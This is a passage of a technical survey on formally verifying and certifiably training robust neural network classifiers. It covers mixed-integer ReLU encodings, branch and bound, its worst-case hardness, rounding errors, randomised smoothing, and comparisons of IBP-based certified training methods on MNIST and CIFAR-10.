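If a = 0, the third constraint forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The two cases describe the ReLU exactly. A stable ReLU needs no extra variable.

If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints would describe the triangle relaxation. For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper bounds on y are y ≤ a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. The largest y they allow is (z + 1)/2, reached at a = (z + 1)/2, and this is the upper edge of the triangle.

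The flat network 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows the difference. At x = 0, setting a = 1/2 lets the subtracted unit output 0.5, which lowers the bound to −0.25. If a must be 0 or 1, the unit can only output 0 at x = 0, and the program finds the true minimum of 0.25.

Some unstable units don't need a binary variable. If a unit in the last hidden layer has a positive weight in the margin, minimising the margin pushes its output y as low as the constraints allow, and the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z already stop it at max(0, z). In that layer, only unstable units with a negative weight need a binary variable, so the flat network needs one instead of two.

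Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, use this observation to halve the number of binary variables in the last hidden layer. They also prove that no similar reduction is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier gets around this limit by treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last. This tightens the bounds on the ReLU inputs, so more units in later layers turn out to be stable. The verifier timed out up to 40% less often than β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier.

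### Splitting one ReLU at a time

Branch and bound starts from a fast relaxation and adds cases only where the relaxation fails:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample, for instance by running the network on the input at which the relaxation reached its lowest value.
3. If the search finds nothing, choose an unstable ReLU and consider two cases, one with its input at most 0 and one with its input at least 0. The ReLU is stable in each.
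4. Repeat the procedure for each case until all the bounds are positive, a counterexample turns up or the time runs out.

In the flat network, the result depends on which unit the verifier splits. Suppose it splits the subtracted unit. When x ≥ 0, this unit outputs exactly x and the added unit outputs at least x, so the network's output is at least 0.25 + x − x = 0.25. When x ≤ 0, the subtracted unit outputs 0 and the added unit outputs at least 0, so the bound is again 0.25 and the proof succeeds in both cases.

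Splitting the added unit first does not improve the bound by itself. In the case x ≥ 0, the bound is 0.25 + x − (0.5x + 0.5) = −0.25 + 0.5x. Its lowest value for x between 0 and 1 is −0.25, the same as before the split. The verifier could make progress by recalculating the range of the other unit's input, because x ≥ 0 makes that unit stable too. In a large network, recalculating these ranges after every split is slow. De Palma and colleagues compute them once, before the first split, and choose the next ReLU with a score that estimates how much its relaxation contributes to the error.

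A fast method also has to use the condition that defines each case. If the verifier minimised −0.25 + 0.5x over the original range from −1 to 1, it would get −0.75, which is worse than without the split. β-CROWN subtracts a term βx, where β can be any non-negative number. Since x is at least 0 in this case, the subtraction never raises the expression, so its minimum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −0.25. In a real network, the verifier uses gradient ascent to adjust one β for each split.

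Verifiers can also split the input range. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers with only a few inputs. It does not work well for images, because halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image even once would create 2^3072 cases.

### Why the number of cases can double with every unit

Consider a network with 20 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a pair of identical units for each input:

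0.25 + (ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁)) + … + (ReLU(x₂₀) − ReLU(x₂₀)).

As before, the output is always 0.25, and each pair lowers the triangle bound by 0.5 until the verifier splits one of its units. A single unsplit pair makes the bound negative, so every case must split a unit in each of the 20 pairs. This requires 2^20 cases, or about a million, and 2^k cases for k pairs in general.

A larger margin reduces this number sharply. If the constant were 5.25 instead of 0.25, the verifier could leave ten pairs unsplit, because they would lower the bound by only 5. It would then need 2^10 cases, about a thousand. Branch and bound therefore takes longest when many unstable units matter and the true margin is barely above zero.

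A person could prove this network robust by checking each pair separately, which takes only 40 cases. The difficulty comes from the method, and a better one might avoid it. But no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Xu and colleagues credit the first proof of this to Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an allowed input that violates a given property, such as correct classification.

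Like the hardness proof of Wang and colleagues, theirs translates logical formulas into networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the statement "a or b or not c" has the value

1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

This is 0 only when a and b are false and c is true. A network with one such unit per statement can check a long list of them. (A full proof has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1 too.)

A counterexample to robustness is a single input and is easy to check. But nobody knows a form of robustness proof that is short for every robust network, and because the verification problem is NP-complete, most experts believe that none exists. In branch and bound, the proof is the full list of cases.

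Such a worst-case result does not predict how long a particular proof will take. Liao and colleagues give a striking example with α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound. They ran it with different time limits per image:

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Attack finds nothing | Certified, 10 s limit | Certified, 2,000 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 0.026 | 90% | 33% | 40% |
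| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 94% | 41% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16,634 | 2/255 | 62% | 34% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on a bound | 107,496 | 8/255 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The verifier left half of the images undecided after 2,000 seconds on the smallest network. It decided every image on the largest network, taking two seconds per image on average, but that network classified only 29% of unaltered images correctly.

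The table also shows that a longer time limit can achieve little. On the smallest network, a limit 200 times as long raised the certified share by 7 percentage points, while the average time rose from 7 to 1,026 seconds. If each split doubles the number of cases, 200 times as much computation allows only seven or eight more splits.

### How training decides whether exact verification works

Standard training does not reward a network for keeping ReLU inputs away from zero across the allowed region, or for keeping a large margin at the region's worst point. Exact verification is slow on the resulting networks because they tend to have many unstable units and small worst-case margins on the images where they are robust.

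Adversarial training raises the worst margins but does not directly reduce the number of unstable units. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, using the same type of architecture as De Palma and colleagues. At ε = 2/255, it had 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under attack, both higher than for the networks trained with MTL-IBP. But a branch-and-bound verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, and *CTBENCH* lists the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero.

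Ten images are a small sample. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would still fail on all ten randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time. The share it can certify is probably low, but it could be well above zero. Even so, at the same radius, branch and bound closed most of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for a network trained partly on interval bounds, and apparently very little of it for an adversarially trained one.

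In 2019, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues tried to make networks easier to verify by reducing the number of unstable units directly. During adversarial training, they computed bounds l and u on the input of each ReLU and added the penalty

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative when a unit is unstable and positive when it is stable. The penalty falls as this product rises, so minimizing it pushes units toward stability. Training also set many weights to exactly zero, which alone made some infeasible verification problems feasible. Adding the stability penalty then made the exact solver another 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the resulting network reached a certified accuracy of 45.9% and a clean accuracy of 61.1%.

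If training makes too many units stable, the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated functions near each image, which may be one reason for the low clean accuracy.

### Time limits and tighter bounds

α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP four times in a row, from 2021 to 2024. It runs on graphics processors, and Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of cases at once. Liao and colleagues point out that the competition has concentrated on fairly easy problems, which verifiers can solve within tens of seconds, with a typical limit of 300 seconds. Good results there do not imply that a verifier can handle a network whose training ignored verification.

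On networks trained for verification, most of the computing time probably goes to a small number of hard images. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP for ε = 2/255. The average was 47 seconds per image, which comes to more than five days for the whole test set on one GPU. If 4% of the images reached the limit, they would account for 40 seconds of that average.

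Kaulen and colleagues compared many training settings to find those that no other setting beat on both clean and certified accuracy. Reducing the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds lowered the total time for their MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 to 208 hours. With the shorter limit, they found essentially the same settings on CIFAR-10 but certified somewhat fewer images, so they still recommend long limits for final results. They also suggest training networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

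For networks that are hard to verify, computing tighter bounds can help more than running the verifier longer. Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN with a short time limit, then use many small mixed-integer programs on the undecided images. Each program computes the bounds of one unit. It encodes a few important ReLUs exactly and uses triangle relaxations for the rest, so its worst-case time grows exponentially only with the number of ReLUs encoded exactly. To choose these ReLUs, the verifier solves the problem once with triangle relaxations for every ReLU and estimates how much each one contributed to the error in that solution.

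On six hard networks, including the first three in the table above, α,β-CROWN alone left 20% to 58% of the images undecided after 2,000 seconds. The combined method left 8% to 15% undecided and took 46 to 420 seconds per image on average, so many of the earlier timeouts came from the search strategy. For the network with 500 ReLUs, a full mixed-integer program with a limit of 10,000 seconds certified 40% of the images, no more than α,β-CROWN did.

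Chiu and colleagues found a similar benefit for attacks limited by the Euclidean length of the change. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, their tighter relaxation raised certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over earlier methods. With branch and bound, the improvement was 27 to 63.5 points.

Even a simple combination of incomplete verifiers can recover proofs. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a verifier based on linear programming certified 14% of the images and a semidefinite one certified 22%. Running the slower semidefinite method only on the images the first had not certified raised the total to 36%, out of at most 48% that could be robust. It also cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes. In theory, the semidefinite method alone should have done at least as well, but its solver often failed to converge.

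### Rounding errors

Complete verifiers are exact for a network that computes with real numbers. Actual software rounds the result of almost every operation. In single precision, the format that most networks use, the number 16,777,217 does not exist, and a computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Suppose a network computes its margin as

(16,777,216 + y) − 16,777,216 − 0.5

and y is 1. The exact margin is 0.5, so a verifier that reasons about real numbers would certify the network. The software computes −0.5 and gives the wrong answer.

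Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who wanted a fragile network to pass verification could insert them. Rounding can also matter in an ordinary network if the certified margin is smaller than the accumulated rounding error. This error can vary between machines because processors may add the same numbers in a different order.

The verifier makes its own rounding errors, so a lower bound it reports as barely positive might be negative. Always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up prevents this. To guarantee anything about the software that runs the network, the verifier must also allow for the network's rounding errors. Both precautions make the bounds slightly looser and the calculation slower. Counterexamples do not have this problem if the attack runs the actual software.

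### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids having to follow a set of inputs through the network. It replaces the classifier f with a new one that makes many copies of the input, adds separate normally distributed noise to each, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. The certificate applies to this new classifier, not to f.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every coordinate, and f gives the same answer with probability p on the noisy copies of an image. If an attacker shifts the image by a Euclidean distance t, this probability can drop to

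Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ)

but no lower, where Φ(a) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The worst case occurs when f has a flat boundary at a right angle to the shift. As long as the probability stays above 1/2, the most frequent answer cannot change. The new classifier is therefore robust up to the distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The argument does not depend on the structure of f, so it works for networks of any size. But p is unknown and has to be estimated by running f on many noisy copies of the input. If f gives the same answer on all n copies, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence.

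Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.43. With σ = 0.25, a certificate for this distance requires p to be at least 0.959. About 165 noisy copies are enough if they all get the same answer, but more are needed if some do not. For a change of 8/255, the distance is about 1.74, and a certificate with the same σ would require roughly four trillion copies. Increasing σ to 1 would reduce the number to 165 again, but the noise would be as large as the full range of pixel values, and the network could hardly recognise anything in the images.

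## CIFAR-10 networks trained to be provable

Verifiers fail on many robust networks because those networks weren't trained to have weights that make the worst-case loss easy to bound. In certified training, a verifier computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss for each training image, and training adjusts the weights to lower that bound. As with the MNIST networks trained on a bound, this can make a network easier to verify as well as more robust.

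### The IBP loss

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained networks on bounds from abstract interpretation in 2018. Soon afterwards, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, beat more sophisticated methods on most benchmarks with the simplest bounds of all, the intervals of IBP. The interval rules give a lower and an upper bound for the score of every class. The training loss uses the worst combination ẑ, which consists of the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others:

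κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L(ẑ, y).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, weighted by κ. The second term, the IBP loss, is never lower than the worst-case loss on that image. If the IBP loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the bounds prove that the correct class has the highest score everywhere within the radius.

The flat network, which always outputs 0.25, shows how weights can adapt to this loss. It can be written as

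0.25 + a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x),

with a = b = 1 and x between −1 and 1. Suppose training can change only a and b. The interval bound on the margin is 0.25 − b, or −0.75, which gives an IBP loss of 1.14, while the true worst-case loss is 0.58. Gradient descent on the IBP loss lowers b. When b reaches 0, the bound is 0.25 and the proof succeeds. The true lowest margin was 0.25 all along, so training has only made the network easier to bound.

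Adversarial training would hardly change b. Once a is slightly larger than b, the margin is lowest at negative x, where both units output 0 and the loss does not depend on either weight.

Gowal and colleagues observed the same adaptation in a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, which they trained on 13 points in a square. The box around the outputs was very loose at first and much tighter after 800 training steps. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the IBP loss for ε = 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 31.56% with intervals alone and 32.04% with an exact solver. At 2/255 the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%. By comparison, Mao and colleagues measured boxes about a thousand times too wide in an adversarially trained network.

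Intervals also take little computation. For a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with the IBP loss, 8.5 seconds with a seven-step attack, and two minutes with an earlier certified method based on linear bounds.

Training with the full radius from the start works poorly. The boxes in an untrained network can be so wide that the IBP loss is enormous, and the easiest way to reduce it may be to make the network ignore its input. A network that gives all ten classes equal scores for every image has boxes of zero width and a loss of only ln 10, about 2.3. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise ε to its final value. They also lower κ from 1 to 1/2 during training. Later researchers shortened this schedule by choosing starting weights that keep the boxes small.

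### Looser bounds can train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations and found that the loosest, intervals, usually gave the best results. This is surprising because looseness should be a disadvantage in training, where the network has to give up accuracy to compensate for errors in the bound. They measured tightness by adding up the share of images that each relaxation could certify over a range of radii on an MNIST network with standard training. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

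| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

HBox treats affine layers exactly and uses a box only for the output of each unstable ReLU. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the final scores.

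On any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. The lower figures for hBox must therefore come from gradient descent failing to find good weights.

Jovanović and colleagues proposed two reasons. The first is that some relaxations make the loss jump when a weight changes slightly. One example is a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum and the interval lower bound are both 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by a line with slope 0 or 1, and here it switches from 0 to 1 at w = 0. Its lower bound on the output is 1 when w is just below zero but equals w for positive w up to 1, so it drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero. At w = 0.1, following the gradient to raise the bound therefore increases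 w, although decreasing w to just below zero would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1.

The HBox bound jumps when a unit becomes stable. In the network ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), the lower bound is −1 − w while the units are unstable, so it falls toward −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units become stable, the terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Just before the jump, the gradient of the bound points toward smaller w, away from the jump.

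The second reason is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move along a straight line, an interval bound changes as a piecewise linear function. In a zonotope, each unstable ReLU contributes the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, and later layers combine many of these ratios. By the study's worst-case estimate, the zonotope bound for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units can be a ratio of polynomials with degrees up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Zonotope bounds are continuous but highly sensitive. HBox bounds are discontinuous but not highly sensitive, CROWN and CROWN-IBP bounds have both problems, and IBP bounds have neither.

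The table covers only five relaxations, so it is limited evidence for this explanation. CROWN-IBP has both problems and zonotopes have only one, yet CROWN-IBP did better on all six combinations of dataset and network in the study. A more controlled experiment supports the idea that jumps matter. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP by moving both bounds on every ReLU input outward by 1.5. The resulting MNIST networks had a certified accuracy of 77.3%. The researchers then moved the bounds by amounts between 0 and 1.5 that jumped as the bounds changed, which made the relaxation strictly tighter than before. Certified accuracy rose to 79.6% with few jumps, but with a thousand times as many it fell to 11.3%, no better than always guessing the same digit.

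### The effect of the radius

Lee, Lee and colleagues reached a similar explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021) by measuring how much the loss and its gradient changed from one training step to the next. On CIFAR-10 with a final ε of 8/255, the methods with tighter bounds had a lower loss than IBP while ε was still small. Their loss then varied much more along the direction of each step, and they ended with fewer certified images.

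The study also includes a theorem that limits how much the gradient can change in one step. Two terms in this limit depend on the slopes of the linear bounds, and one of them grows with ε. Both terms are zero for IBP, because interval bounds are constants and have zero slope. These terms may be why the disadvantage of tighter methods depends on the radius. The table gives certified accuracies for the same small CIFAR-10 network, verified with each training method's own bound. CAP is a training method that uses the same ReLU relaxation as zonotopes. The last column shows a new method by Lee and colleagues, which resembles CROWN-IBP but adjusts the slopes of the lower lines with one gradient step. This tightens the bound and sets many slopes to zero, which makes the loss smoother.

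| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP | Adjusted slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

At the smallest radius, both tighter methods beat IBP. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, also found that tighter relaxations gave better CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and for perturbations limited by their Euclidean length. The paradox therefore arises mainly at large radii, and results from the method with adjusted slopes suggest that a tight bound can help there too if the loss is smooth enough.

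### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima cause the paradox, removing them should make tight relaxations better for training. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over many normally distributed changes to the weights. They proved that this average has no jumps.

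In the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, smoothing turns CROWN's jump at w = 0 into a steep slope. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the slope of the bound at w = 0.1 changes from 1 to about −1.6, so gradient ascent decreases w toward better values. At w = 0.5 the smoothing has almost no effect, because the jump is five standard deviations away. Too much noise would blur the useful structure of the loss.

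Balauca and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of three relaxations. At each step, they estimated the gradient of the smoothed loss from its values at 256 random perturbations of the weights. They then computed every network's certified accuracy with the same complete verifier, so differences between verifiers could not affect the ranking.

| Bound used in training | ε = 2/255, ordinary | ε = 2/255, smoothed | ε = 8/255, ordinary | ε = 8/255, smoothed |
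|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 37.69% | 34.09% | 25.72% | 21.75% |
| CROWN-IBP | 35.75% | 37.51% | 22.66% | 21.40% |
| DeepPoly | 36.72% | 38.95% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, the tightest relaxation gave the best results at both radii, as the explanation predicts. With ordinary training, IBP did best even at 2/255, unlike in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, who used other networks and verifiers. At 8/255, ordinary IBP training still gave a better network than any training with smoothing. One possible reason is that the gradient estimates are imprecise. Balauca and colleagues also suggest that a large radius may require the strong restriction that loose bounds impose on the weights. They acknowledge that jumps, roughness and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox.

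A faster version averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. With this version, DeepPoly training reached a certified accuracy of 59.34% on a network with 1.25 million weights, for perturbations of up to 2/255. MTL-IBP, which mixes attack loss and interval loss, reached 56.36%. DeepPoly still required too much computation for the larger network on which researchers usually compare certified training methods.

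### When tighter bounds certify less

A relaxation that is tighter on standard networks can be looser on networks trained with IBP. For the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with w = 0.1, interval bounds give the exact minimum of 1, while CROWN's linear bounds give 0.1. Training on the IBP loss may favour weights that make interval bounds tight, even if linear bounds are loose.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, report a possible example. They trained small sequence models, which read a text word by word and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker could replace words with synonyms. On every model trained with IBP, intervals certified more reviews than CROWN-IBP did: between 38.5% and 59%, compared with between 9% and 48%. However, the CROWN-IBP software computed looser boxes for the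 hidden layers than the study's own interval code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tightness.

### Mixing attacks with boxes

The IBP loss is often far above the true worst-case loss, so training on it restricts the network more than robustness requires. The loss under attack is below the true worst-case loss, and training on it leaves the network hard to verify. Two newer methods use a loss between these two.

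SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes the IBP loss on a small box that contains an adversarial example. If a pixel has the value 0.50, ε is 0.03 and PGD moves the pixel to 0.53, a box with a tenth of the full width can cover 0.524 to 0.530. With 3,072 pixel values, such a box contains only 10^−3072 of the allowed region's volume, but it is near a point where the loss is high. In the flat network with a = b = 1, intervals give −0.75 for the full range of x and 0.05 for the range from 0.8 to 1.0. The interval error still contributes to the loss but no longer dominates it.

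MTL-IBP keeps the full box and reduces its weight:

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (IBP loss).

Suppose the loss under attack is 0.8 and the IBP loss is 100 because the boxes are very wide. With α = 0.5, the total is about 50, almost all of it from the boxes. With α = 0.004, it is about 1.2, of which the boxes contribute 0.4. Training still narrows the boxes, but most of the loss comes from actual errors on perturbed images.

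Neither loss is a sound bound on the worst-case loss. The worst allowed change may lie outside SABR's small box, and the weighted sum in MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The final certificates are still sound, because a sound verifier checks the trained network on the entire allowed region, regardless of how its weights were chosen. If the training loss underestimated the worst case, the verifier finds fewer proofs, but it does not certify a non-robust image.

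Giving up the sound bound makes the result depend more on verification after training. Using a complete verifier, Müller and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 62.84% for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When Kaulen and colleagues trained another network with the same settings, linear bounds certified only 46.29% of the images. In their study of certified training and empirical robustness, De Palma and colleagues explain that better branch-and-bound verifiers motivated these mixed losses.

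### Certified accuracy in 2026

Published comparisons of certified training methods can be misleading, because each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers usually report results for only one choice of settings. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods in the same way on the same seven-layer convolutional network. For each method and radius, they ran three automated searches, each trying 100 combinations of settings, including learning rates, schedules, loss weights and the radius used in training. They ranked the resulting networks by clean accuracy and by certified accuracy, which they measured with fast incomplete verifiers. They then tested a selection of the best networks with a complete verifier, limited to 1,000 seconds per image.

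The table lists one of the resulting networks for each method and radius. Other settings give slightly higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy, or the reverse.

| Method | ε = 2/255, clean | ε = 2/255, certified | ε = 8/255, clean | ε = 8/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40% | 55.54% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
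| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than plain IBP in both clean and certified accuracy. SABR reached the highest clean accuracies, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, the certified accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. Retraining with other random seeds changed results by up to half a point, so the order of the top methods at 8/255 means little. The newer methods still have somewhat higher clean accuracy in these examples, but well-tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP also produced some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

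Better tuning accounts for some of the progress that earlier papers attributed to new losses. For example, tuning raised CROWN-IBP's clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 above the published 67.60% and 57.11%. Giving the ordinary loss more weight early in training mattered for the older methods, although later researchers had considered it unnecessary. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by only about 3 percentage points since Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04%.

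All of these results are probably too optimistic. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The networks chosen this way were worse than the best ones chosen on the test set, for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Setting images aside may leave fewer for training, which could explain part of the difference. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

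If the settings were chosen using the test images, the certificates for those images are still valid, but the certified share overstates the share to expect on other images.

### The cost of provability

Certified networks misclassify many more unaltered images than other networks do. At 8/255, the IBP network in the table gets almost half of them wrong, though it has proofs for about 69% of the images it classifies correctly. The most robust adversarially trained networks, which nobody can certify to a comparable degree, keep about 75% accuracy under attack at this radius.

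A better verifier could not close this gap with the same networks. Kaulen and colleagues retrained an IBP network with earlier settings and obtained 48.04% clean accuracy, 33.63% certified accuracy with fast verifiers, and 36.93% accuracy under attack. Since robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, perfect verification could raise certified accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. Training made the network easy to verify, but it also left fewer images on which the network is robust.

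De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with IBP, CROWN-IBP and two other certified methods, and measured robustness with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, certified training lowered clean accuracy by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy under attack by up to 15. On TinyImageNet, the losses were as high as 35 and 20 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, however, the best certified method was more accurate under attack than adversarial training.

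To find out what affects the gap between certified and adversarial training, De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre. The gap grew when they allowed larger perturbations and when they moved the spheres closer together. At the smallest separations, certified training with CAP was up to 30 percentage points worse than adversarial training without an attack and up to 35 points worse under attack. They attribute this to a larger number of unstable ReLUs.

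The study did not include SABR or MTL-IBP, which reduce the loss of accuracy at small radii. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues retrained was less accurate than the adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH*, by about 9 percentage points without an attack and about 4 points under attack. The comparison is approximate because the two groups may have used attacks of different strength.

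Certified-training losses can also increase accuracy under attack if researchers tune them for that purpose. De Palma and colleagues noticed that networks trained with stronger attacks had a lower IBP loss, even though training had not minimised it. They therefore added an interval term to training with one-step attacks, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting. One of their losses, Exp-IBP, multiplies powers of the two parts:

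(loss under attack)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α.

With this loss and with MTL-IBP, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 no longer led to catastrophic overfitting at a perturbation radius of 8/255 or 24/255. At 24/255, adding an interval term to a one-step attack with random noise gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than training with five steps of PGD, and took less time. A simpler penalty had similar effects. Computing it takes one pass of the perturbation radius through the network, with each weight replaced by its absolute value, which gives an upper limit on the width of the final box.

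On shallower networks trained for longer, even pure IBP withstood attacks better than ten-step adversarial training at large radii. Such comparisons depend on the quality of the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, Gowal and colleagues had earlier measured 34.77% accuracy under attack for IBP and 24.05% for adversarial training, but a larger network adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues had reached 47.04% under a somewhat weaker attack.

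The weight α that is best against attacks is usually not the best for proofs. De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP for certification at 8/255 on an 18-layer residual network, and intervals then certified almost 20% of the images. But the network was much less accurate under attack than one trained without the interval term.
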